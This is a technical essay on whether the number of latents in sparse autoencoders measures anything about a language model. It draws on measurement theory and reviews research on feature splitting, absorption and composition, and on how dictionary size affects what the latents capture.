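Heilmann (2014), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, proposes a more modest reading of the theory, as a library of theorems about which relations, real or imagined, numbers can represent. This reading avoids the common criticism that the theory ignores measurement error and how instruments are built. To use a theorem from the library, Heilmann says, we need well-defined relations and a set of objects with clear conditions for membership. Frege's criterion for countable concepts is an attempt to say what such conditions must achieve.

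Heilmann also suggests using the theorems for "backwards engineering", which means starting with a number already in use and working out what objects and relations would have to exist for it to represent something. For example, economists have long discounted future benefits at a yearly rate that no measurement procedure produced. Statistics from SAEs are good candidates for this treatment, because researchers already use them and their foundations are unclear.

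Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, objects that Heilmann's reading separates the theorems from the scientific problems that motivated them. Rizza holds that measurement theory is meant to encode empirical content so that someone can recover it, and that structure-preserving mappings are only one way to do so. In the paper's example, a sender divides a sea chart into 35 squares and transmits 35 digits, with a 1 for each square that contains an island. The receiver factors 35 into 5 × 7, draws a grid of that shape and finds the three islands. By this standard, a latent count is informative about a model only if someone who has the number but not the dictionary can recover a fact about the model from it.

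Heilmann and Rizza disagree about what the theory is for, but both accounts require the objects to be settled first. When the choice of objects is itself partly up to us, the standard test is too lenient, because it changes only the numbers. The obvious remedy is to change the objects too. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all divisions that describe a situation equally well, and let $A_D$ be the set of objects that a division $D$ yields. A statement is meaningful in the extended sense if its truth or falsity is the same for every $D$ in $\mathcal{D}$ and for every admissible assignment of numbers to the objects in $A_D$. This extends the standard theory, which in effect assumes that $\mathcal{D}$ has only one member. For people in a room, that assumption is correct and the two tests agree.

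An example with coins shows how the tests can give different results. Ann has a 50-cent coin and a 20-cent coin, and Ben has three 20-cent coins. Ben has more coins, but Ann has more money, and her coins are worth more on average (35 cents against 20). If a shopkeeper changes Ann's 50-cent coin into five 10-cent coins, Ann still has more money, but she now has more coins than Ben (six against three), and hers are worth less on average (11.7 cents against 20).

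Both counts of Ann's coins were correct, and they might matter to someone designing a purse. But if the question is how well off Ann is, and it doesn't matter how the money is divided into coins, then "Ben has more coins" and "Ann's coins are worth more on average" are both meaningless in the extended sense. Both statements pass the standard test, the first because a count has no admissible transformation except the trivial one, and the second because switching from cents to euros doesn't affect the comparison.

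Counts can measure an amount if the pieces are equal. Luce and Suppes consider a set of objects any two of which balance on a pair of scales. If $f$ and $f^*$ both represent the weight of collections of these objects, then for a collection $C$ of $n$ of them

$$\frac{f(C)}{f^*(C)} = \frac{n f(a)}{n f^*(a)} = \frac{f(a)}{f^*(a)} ,$$

which is the same for every collection. The number of objects then measures weight on a ratio scale. Had the shopkeeper changed all the money into one-cent coins, the counts of 70 and 60 would have measured wealth in the same way, and changing everything into half-cents would have doubled both. Changing some coins and not others has no such uniform effect, so ratios between counts do not survive it.

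Several fields have found that a numerical result can depend on which objects are chosen. In geography, an average can change when borders are redrawn. In chemistry, Cooper and Humphry's *The ontological distinction between units and entities* describes the mole as proportional to the number of "specified elementary entities" in a sample. The entities must be specified because one mole of oxygen molecules contains two moles of oxygen atoms. In educational testing, *Counting as Metaphor* observes that people who add up correct answers treat the answers as all one kind of thing. The philosopher Aglaia von Götz argues in *Counting Partial Objects* that the result of everyday counting depends on the kind of object and on the context, and that even these may not fully determine it.

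The closest precedent comes from AI evaluation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks in one statistical model, using the average score on each benchmark as input. Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, although no answer to any question has changed. For example, a system that scores 90% on one benchmark and 50% on another has a plain average of 70%, but splitting the first benchmark into two halves, with a score of 90% on each, raises the average to 76.7%. The paper describes this sensitivity to splitting as the failure of a desirable invariance property, and proposes working with individual questions in future.

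To apply the extended test, we have to decide which divisions belong in $\mathcal{D}$. For length, we can use the uniqueness theorem to derive the admissible transformations from the relations among the rods, but for divisions we have to argue that two divisions describe the same facts equally well. If we admit too few, the test is as lenient as before. If we admit every division, almost no numerical statement passes, not even one about the number of people in a room, because we could always count halves of people. The argument is easy for coins, since shops exchange them at fixed rates, but for SAEs it has to start from what happens to the latents when a researcher enlarges the dictionary.

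## How one latent becomes several

A wider dictionary may have latents for features that a narrower one missed. It may also describe the same activations with more latents. The count rises either way, so to interpret the increase we need to know how much a dictionary can change while its reconstructions stay the same.

### Eight ways to rewrite a dictionary

Besides the reconstruction, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, we can keep track of L0, the directions and the total activation

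$$T = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, $T$ is the average penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. Primes will mark the rewritten dictionary.

The simplest change is to reorder the latents by a permutation $\pi$:

$$f'_i = f_{\pi(i)}, \qquad d'_i = d_{\pi(i)} .$$

Only the labels change, so latent 4,000 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 4,000 in another. We can also rescale each latent by a positive number $\sigma_i$:

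$$f'_i = f_i / \sigma_i, \qquad d'_i = \sigma_i d_i .$$

This rescaling leaves L0, $T$ and the orientation of every direction unchanged. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this symmetry to compare the L1 penalties of Bricken and colleagues and of Templeton and colleagues, which handle the lengths of the directions differently. The two penalties have the same optimal solutions up to rescaling, so if the later one, from Templeton and colleagues, gives better SAEs, it must be because training gets closer to the optimum.

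Adding a dead latent changes only the width, and the latent can have any direction:

$$f'_{m+1}(x) = 0 \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad d'_{m+1} \ \text{ arbitrary} .$$

Duplication replaces a latent with two that share its direction and fire together, for some $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$f'_{i1} = c f_i, \quad f'_{i2} = (1-c) f_i, \qquad d'_{i1} = d'_{i2} = d_i .$$

The two activations add up to the old one, so $T$ is unchanged, but L0 rises because two latents fire where one did. In an exact split, the new latents also share the old direction but fire on separate inputs. Divide the inputs that activate latent $i$ into sets $A_1, \dots, A_K$, and let

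$$f'_{ik}(x) = f_i(x) \ \text{ if } x \in A_k, \ \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad d'_{ik} = d_i .$$

Now L0 stays the same too.

The remaining changes alter the directions. Suppose latents $i$ and $j$ have directions of unit length and always have the same strength $a$ when they are active together. Composition adds a latent for the combination and silences the other two on those inputs:

$$f'_{ij} = a \lVert d_i + d_j \rVert, \quad f'_i = f'_j = 0, \qquad d'_{ij} = \frac{d_i + d_j}{\lVert d_i + d_j \rVert} .$$

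Absorption is possible when one latent is more general than the other, so that $j$ is never active without $i$. Latent $j$ can then take over the combined direction itself, and no new latent is necessary. On the inputs that activate both,

$$f'_j = a \lVert d_i + d_j \rVert, \quad f'_i = 0, \qquad d'_j = \frac{d_i + d_j}{\lVert d_i + d_j \rVert} ,$$

while latent $i$ continues to fire on its other inputs. Finally, a group of latents $S$ can give way to another group $S'$ whose directions span the same subspace:

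$$\sum_{i \in S'} f'_i d'_i = \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i, \qquad \operatorname{span}\{d'_i : i \in S'\} = \operatorname{span}\{d_i : i \in S\} .$$

For example, four latents that point north, east, south and west can reconstruct every point on a circle, and so can four that point northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. The northernmost point needs a total activation of 1 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second, and for the northeastern point these values are swapped. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the average total activation is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ for both dictionaries, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor either one.

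| Change | Number of latents | Total activation | L0 | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling | Same | Same | Same | Same, apart from length |
| Adding dead latents | Rises | Same | Same | Unused ones added |
| Duplication | Rises | Same | Rises | Same |
| Exact split | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Composition | Usually rises | Falls | Falls | New |
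| Absorption | Same | Falls | Falls | Specific latent's direction changes |
| Change of basis | Can change | Can change | Can change | New, in the same subspace |

If we reorder, rescale, duplicate or exactly split an SAE's latents, or add a dead one, the SAE still builds each reconstruction from the same amounts of the same directions. It is hard to see what fact about the model could favour one version over another. The other changes are more debatable because a network's later layers might use "blue" and "square" as separate variables, in which case a dictionary with a single latent for blue squares would describe the network less well.

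### An exact split leaves the loss unchanged

Suppose a latent is active on French text and, for simplicity, that all of this text is either news or fiction. We replace the latent with two that have the same direction, one for French news and one for French fiction. On a token from a news story, the news latent has the same activation as the old latent and the fiction latent's activation is zero, so the reconstruction, the sum of the activations and the number of active latents are all unchanged.

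Splitting the latent therefore leaves the loss unchanged, whether the SAE uses an L1 penalty, penalizes L0 or keeps the $k$ largest activations. We could split every latent, and then split the results again, until the dictionary had two, four or a thousand times as many latents and the same loss. The splits don't have to mean anything to a person. Splitting the French latent by whether the token comes in the first or second half of a document would also keep the loss the same. So the training objective cannot determine the number of latents by itself.

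A real encoder can split a latent exactly if the activation vector contains something that distinguishes the two sets of inputs. Say the old latent had the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + \beta)$, and French fiction always contains a direction $u$ that is absent from French news. The latent for news can then have the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + \beta - C\, u \cdot x)$, which is zero on fiction for a large enough $C$ and equals the old value on news.

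Dorrell found the same freedom in the simplest case, where the data lie along a single line. An optimal dictionary needs at most two alive latents, one for each direction along the line. Solutions with more can be equally good, because latents that point the same way can divide the inputs among themselves or be scaled copies of each other. But in an experiment with ten latents, only two were active after training. Dorrell does not know why training led to this solution rather than another equally good one. Training may therefore avoid needless splits even when the loss does not require it, at least on very simple data.

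### Six latents become nine

There is reason to expect splits because many that also change the latents' directions lower the loss. In the example of coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary of nine latents replaces one of six. Let $c$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the directions for "blue" and "square". If we ignore the offset $b$, a blue square has the activation vector $x = c + s$. The smaller dictionary reconstructs it with two latents, each with activation 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

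In the larger dictionary, the latent for blue squares has the unit direction $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$, and its activation is

$$x \cdot \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1 + 1}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 .$$

Multiplying this activation by the direction gives $c + s$ again, so the reconstruction is still perfect. The number of active latents falls from two to one and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41, although the model and the data have not changed.

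Combining latents lowers the L1 penalty because of the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route to a point is never longer than a route in several legs. If the two directions have cosine similarity $\cos\theta$, the combined latent has a penalty of $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$ instead of 2. That is 1.73 for a similarity of 0.5, and 2, with no reduction, when the directions coincide. With $r$ perpendicular features of equal strength, the penalty falls from $r$ to $\sqrt{r}$. An L0 penalty favours composition even more, because it counts one latent instead of two. In a TopK SAE, a combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. These effects don't require colour and shape to be correlated.

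The number of latents could grow beyond nine. If "blue" and "square" vary independently in strength, the direction of their sum depends on their relative strengths, so a single direction no longer reconstructs every blue square exactly. Adding latents for different proportions of blue and square would then lower the loss again.

A latent for a combination of known features can even lower the loss more than a latent for a new feature. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present, latents reconstruct exactly, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A latent for a feature missing from the dictionary removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. A latent for a combination of two known features lowers the loss by only $0.1 \times (2 - 1.41) \approx 0.059$ each time the combination occurs, but its total effect is larger if the combination is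 more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. A large dictionary can therefore have latents for many combinations and still have none for some rare features.

One latent can become several even when the data has no combinable parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with random points scattered around two centres in a 100-dimensional space, so the data has only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The other 998 latents don't correspond to further features, because the rest of the data is random scatter.

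### How a general latent gets exceptions

Composition usually needs extra latents, but the loss can fall without them when one feature is a special case of another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call two features a hierarchy if the specific one never occurs without the general one. In their example, the specific feature is the word "short" and the general one is starting with S.

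Let $v_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v_2$ the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of unit length. The general feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the specific one with probability $p_{11}$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents and a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
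| General latent | $v_1 - \delta v_2$ | $v_1$ |
| Specific latent | $v_2$ | $v_2 + \delta v_1$ |

On a word like "sun", whose activation vector is $v_1$, the general latent has activation 1 and the specific latent 0, and the reconstruction is $v_1$. On "short", whose activation vector is $v_1 + v_2$, the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\, v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2 .$$

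It is perfect for every $\delta$, but the average sum of the activations is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} ,$$

which gets smaller as $\delta$ grows. At $\delta = 1$, the general latent fires on words that start with S, except "short". Its description would still look right on most examples.

The proof has some gaps, which Shi and colleagues point out. It covers one family of solutions, so it does not establish that the best solution overall has absorption. It also leaves the length of the specific latent's direction, $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, out of the penalty. This second gap is easy to close. With the length included, the penalty is

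$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10} ,$$

which still falls over the whole range, from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ to $1.41\,p_{11} + p_{10}$. The saving on "short" is the same as the saving on a blue square.

Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in SAEs trained on artificial data. They built the data from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and gave the SAE four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the general latent stopped firing on cases with both features, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still had as many latents as there were features, but two of the latents no longer matched one feature each. In further experiments, absorption was partial when the features varied in strength.

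### Hierarchies are unstable at an optimum

Dorrell generalizes this result by asking which sets of latents could be an optimum of the training objective at all. Take a latent $g$ for dogs and a latent $s$ for labradors, with directions of unit length at an angle $\theta$. We can move a little of the dog direction into the labrador latent without changing the reconstruction:

$$(f_g - \delta f_s)\, d_g + f_s\, (d_s + \delta d_g) = f_g d_g + f_s d_s .$$

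Activations cannot be negative, so this works only if $f_g - \delta f_s \geq 0$ on every input. Because every labrador is a dog, the dog latent is active whenever the labrador latent is, and a small enough $\delta$ satisfies the condition. If the labrador latent ever fired alone, no positive $\delta$ would. Taking the lengths of the directions into account, the penalty starts to fall at the rate

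$$\mathbb{E}[f_s]\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

as $\delta$ rises from zero. This is positive unless the two directions are identical. A dictionary with separate latents for dogs and labradors is therefore never optimal if the dog latent fires on all dogs, whatever the angle between them.

Dorrell's derivation gives a condition on any pair of latents $i$ and $j$. At an optimum, $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$ must lie within the range of values that latent $j$'s activation, divided by its mean, takes on inputs where latent $i$ is off. Independent sparse features easily satisfy this condition, since each can take any of its values while the other is off. But the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so the range shrinks to the single value 0 and $\cos\theta_{ij}$ must equal 1. The full version of the condition applies to all latents at once.

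A dictionary can avoid this instability by making the latents mutually exclusive. It may split "dog" into one latent for each breed, or keep a general dog latent that fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one part is "none of the others". If labradors have no latent of their own, an optimal dictionary also mixes their direction into the general dog latent.

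A network might well represent both dogs in general and labradors in particular, but an optimal SAE would not have a separate latent for each, whether or not it did. So the lack of a hierarchy among the latents is not evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

To see whether real SAEs obey the condition, Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to layer 4, which it wasn't trained on, 146 pairs did. On French Wikipedia, a latent for foreign words in English text fired so widely that some grammatical latents fired only alongside it. But the test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the specific latent fires without the general one on just one token.

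### One latent per ray

Hierarchies are unstable at any dictionary width, but the dictionary replaces independent features, such as colour and shape, with combinations only if it has spare latents. Dorrell builds on earlier work by Bach and colleagues to derive what happens when latents are no longer scarce.

Suppose several latents with different unit directions $d_i$ are active on one datapoint, and let $y = \sum_i f_i d_i$ be their joint contribution. A single new latent with direction $y / \lVert y \rVert$ and activation $\lVert y \rVert$ makes the same contribution with a lower sparsity penalty, since $\lVert y \rVert < \sum_i f_i$ by the triangle inequality. With enough latents, then, one optimal solution gives every datapoint its own latent, with no others active on it.

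Datapoints on the same ray from the offset $b$ can share a latent, because the active latent points from $b$ towards the datapoint. Points very close to $b$ need no latent, because encoding them would increase the loss. The smallest optimal dictionary has one latent for each ray that contains at least one of the remaining datapoints. When the penalty is weak, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

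A language model's activations probably don't lie along a few rays, as the points on a four-armed cross do. If hardly any two activation vectors lie on the same ray, the optimal number of latents is close to the number of datapoints. Collecting twice as much text would then roughly double that number, so it would measure the training sample rather than the model.

Dorrell also gives a test for whether one more latent would lower the loss. If the loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, a new latent can lower it as long as the error on some datapoint is longer than $\lambda$. The penalty makes each active latent fall short by $\lambda$ in its own direction. With separate latents for "blue" and "square", the error on a blue square therefore has length $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, so an extra latent helps. If a single latent represents blue squares instead, the error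 has length $\lambda$ and another latent would not help. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss kept falling over the whole range of their experiments, which fits this account, although finding previously missing features would also lower the loss.

The proofs assume an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty, in which the activations on each datapoint take whatever values minimize the loss. A real encoder has to compute them with one matrix, one offset and a ReLU. The two problems have the same solution if the directions are perpendicular, for example, but not in general. The condition on pairs is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. The result about rays also concerns the best solution, which training may not find. Dorrell's guarantee that every local optimum is global requires a dictionary with at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ datapoints. For 500 million tokens, that is about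 $10^{17}$ latents, billions of times as many as in any dictionary mentioned so far. We can therefore infer from the limit which direction widening pushes a dictionary, but not how far real dictionaries have moved.

### Dividing a limited number of latents

At realistic widths, a latent spent on one feature is not available for another. In the allocation model of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents. If $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on that feature when it occurs, training amounts to minimizing

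$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

We can then ask how many features receive at least one latent, a number the paper calls $D(N)$.

Discrete features, which are either absent or present at a fixed strength, are the simplest case. Such a feature causes a loss of 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. $N$ latents are best used to represent the $N$ most common features, one each, so $D(N) = N$ and the number of latents equals the number of discovered features.

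A continuous feature is different. A network might represent the day of the week or the time of day as a position on a circle. Suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a unit circle. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs both latents, and by trigonometry its total activation is

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)} .$$

This equals 1.414 for 4 latents, 1.082 for 8 and 1.009 for 24. A latent pointing straight at the point would give 1, so each increase in $n$ lowers the value, but by less and less. In the paper, ReLU SAEs trained on such a circle did tile it this way, with each latent covering a short arc. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

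To see what this does to $D(N)$, the paper assumes two power laws. Feature frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, and the loss on every feature falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, an additional latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. The gain for feature $i$ is $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all features gives

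$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} ,$$

for some constant $\kappa$. The rarest discovered feature has rank $D$ and receives about one latent, so $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$. Adding up all the latents, we get

$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma} .$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. This gives $D \approx (1-\gamma)N$, so the number of features is proportional to the number of latents, with a ratio that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, there are about four latents per feature.

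If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum approaches a constant, so

$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} .$$

The share of latents that correspond to newly discovered features now shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many discovered features. The common continuous features take up most of the additional latents.

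A single continuous feature can have this effect. In the paper's simulation, the most common feature was continuous and all the others were discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Since each discrete feature needs one latent, the remaining 97 million or so went to the continuous one.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

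The paper leaves open whether real SAEs are in this second regime, because that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is known. Estimating $\alpha$ from how often latents fire assumes one latent per feature, which is the assumption in question. A speculative estimate from the scaling laws of language models puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. For points on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the paper reports a measured $\beta$ of about 0.05. With these values, the exponent of $N$ would lie between 0.78 and 0.98, so the effect could be substantial or almost absent.

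The doubt comes from data in which the distance from the centre also varies, as it would if a feature could be strong or weak. On such data, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, enough for one positive and one negative latent along each axis. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes this kind of data as more realistic.

Dorrell's idealized SAE would still tile the circle here, because points at different distances can lie on the same ray. Trained SAEs do not, probably because of the encoder. A ReLU latent fires when the input extends far enough in its direction, or $r\cos\theta > t$ for a point at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ from that direction. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold $t$ just below 1 fires only on a narrow arc. But if the distance varies from 0.5 to 2, the threshold must be below 0.5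 to include the nearest points, and the latent then also fires on the farthest points up to about 75 degrees away on either side.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. If many latents tiled one feature, neighbouring latents should have almost identical directions. Few latents in the examined Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbours. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, but they could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

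Later work found clearer signs of tiling in a language model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined continuous features such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. In principle, a few latents that span the right subspace can reconstruct every point of such a feature, but the trained SAEs used many more. For the year feature, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers call this mix of local tiles and overlapping, partly redundant latents "dilution".

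This shows that real SAEs can give a continuous feature many more latents than it has dimensions. It does not show that they are in the regime where $D(N)/N$ goes to zero, which depends on how the number of latents per feature grows with the dictionary. Two dictionaries of equal size can also use different numbers of latents for the same circle if they differ in $k$, the number of latents that can be active at once. In a test on artificial data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionary at 512 latents and varied only $k$. Near $k = 4$, small groups of latents spanned the right subspaces. A smaller $k$ split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and a larger $k$ made many redundant latents fire on each point.

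## What changes with dictionary size in experiments

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could almost all represent new features, or almost all divide old features more finely. To find out what they do, researchers have trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and compared the latents.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of dictionary sizes on their one-layer model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

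Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart because one responded more to letters and the other to digits. The digit latent also made the model less likely to predict another digit, since two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. The third latent fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. It looked random until the researchers noticed how strongly it responded to a token that encodes six spaces. Under the training loss, the split could have been meaningless, but it matched a real difference in the data that nobody had been looking for.

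When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific text across the three dictionaries, they found that latents at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next. We therefore can't convert a count at one size into a count at another by working out how many latents each one splits into. Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary summarizes this set. If so, finding the correct number of latents matters less for understanding a model, but the number of latents in a smaller dictionary still isn't the number of true features.

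Templeton and colleagues also saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary with one million latents had one latent for San Francisco, which became two in the dictionary with four million and eleven in the dictionary with 34 million. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" studied such gains more systematically by searching for latents specific to particular concepts. The researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had a language model describe each one. A person then judged whether each description was specifically about the concept. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

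"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested how the chance that a chemical element, city, animal or food has its own latent depends on how often its name occurs in text. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, the chance was even at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the three dictionaries' curves of chance against frequency nearly coincide.

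That pattern suggests that latents go to common concepts first and to rarer ones as the dictionary grows. We can interpret a count of element latents because there is a complete list of known elements, so we can say what fraction of them a dictionary covers. There is no such list for San Francisco, so we can't tell whether eleven latents cover most of what the model represents about the city or very little of it. A dictionary may also capture a concept without having a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

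### Error falls while L0 stays level

Leask and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with their eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the one before. They trained all eight on the residual stream (the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to) before layer 8, with 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Change in error from previous size |
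|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% |

From 3,072 latents upward, L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9 while the error falls by another 40%. The larger dictionaries use about the same number of latents per token, but those latents fit the token better. The gains shrink as the dictionary grows, but they don't stop at any width tested.

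The table doesn't show why the fit improves. A latent for something the smaller dictionary missed would lower the error, but so would replacing one rough direction with several more exact ones. Comparing dictionaries at equal L0 isn't perfectly fair either, because a narrow dictionary tracks fewer features, so its best L0 is generally lower than a wide one's. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs with 25 latents on artificial data with 50 features. Their latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents were still somewhat mixed because the dictionary was too narrow.

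### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate the two explanations. They add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, and the combined SAE now adds it twice.

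For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure". The closest latent in the dictionary of 768 responds to "suggest", "note" and "report", and the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. By contrast, a latent for the word "with" has a near-copy in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

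Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort them by similarity. A latent is "novel" if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and otherwise it is a "reconstruction" latent. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents separately to the dictionary of 768:

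| Highest similarity to the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement, although the exact share would depend on the order of the changes.

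Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked each one to every smaller-dictionary latent it resembled, then swapped the resulting groups whole. Single swaps nearly always lowered L0, though most also raised the error a little. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, the researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The same procedure worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

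Some groups contain one old latent and two more specific new ones, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a new latent resembles several old ones, as a latent for blue squares would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Discovery, splitting and composition therefore all occur when the dictionary grows, and all add to the number of latents.

### What the similarity threshold decides

We can be much more confident that some latents are novel than about how many are. Bussmann and Leask say they chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, near the point where adding a latent goes from usually lowering the error to usually raising it. By this threshold, 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary are novel (657 of 1,536), although the introduction to their post gives about 35%. If we instead call a latent novel whenever adding it lowers the error, the share is 59% (909 of 1,536).

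A simple calculation shows why the crossover should lie near 0.7. Suppose a latent in the larger dictionary contributes a vector $y$ to the reconstruction, and the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the part of $y$ that lies along its own most similar direction. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is $c$, the smaller dictionary's squared error is

$$(1 - c^2)\,\lVert y \rVert^2 .$$

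Adding the new latent supplies the missing part but counts the old part twice, so the squared error becomes

$$c^2\, \lVert y \rVert^2 .$$

This is an improvement only if $c^2 < 1/2$, or $c < 0.71$. At that threshold, half of the latent's contribution (in squared length) is new. A "reconstruction" latent can therefore add much new information, and a "novel" one can repeat much of what was already there.

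The threshold can also misclassify a latent. A latent that combines $r$ perpendicular features of equal strength has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{r}$ with each of them. A latent for "blue square" ($r = 2$) has a similarity of 0.71, just enough to count as reconstruction. A latent for "large blue square" ($r = 3$) has a similarity of 0.58, so it counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary already has latents for "large", "blue" and "square".

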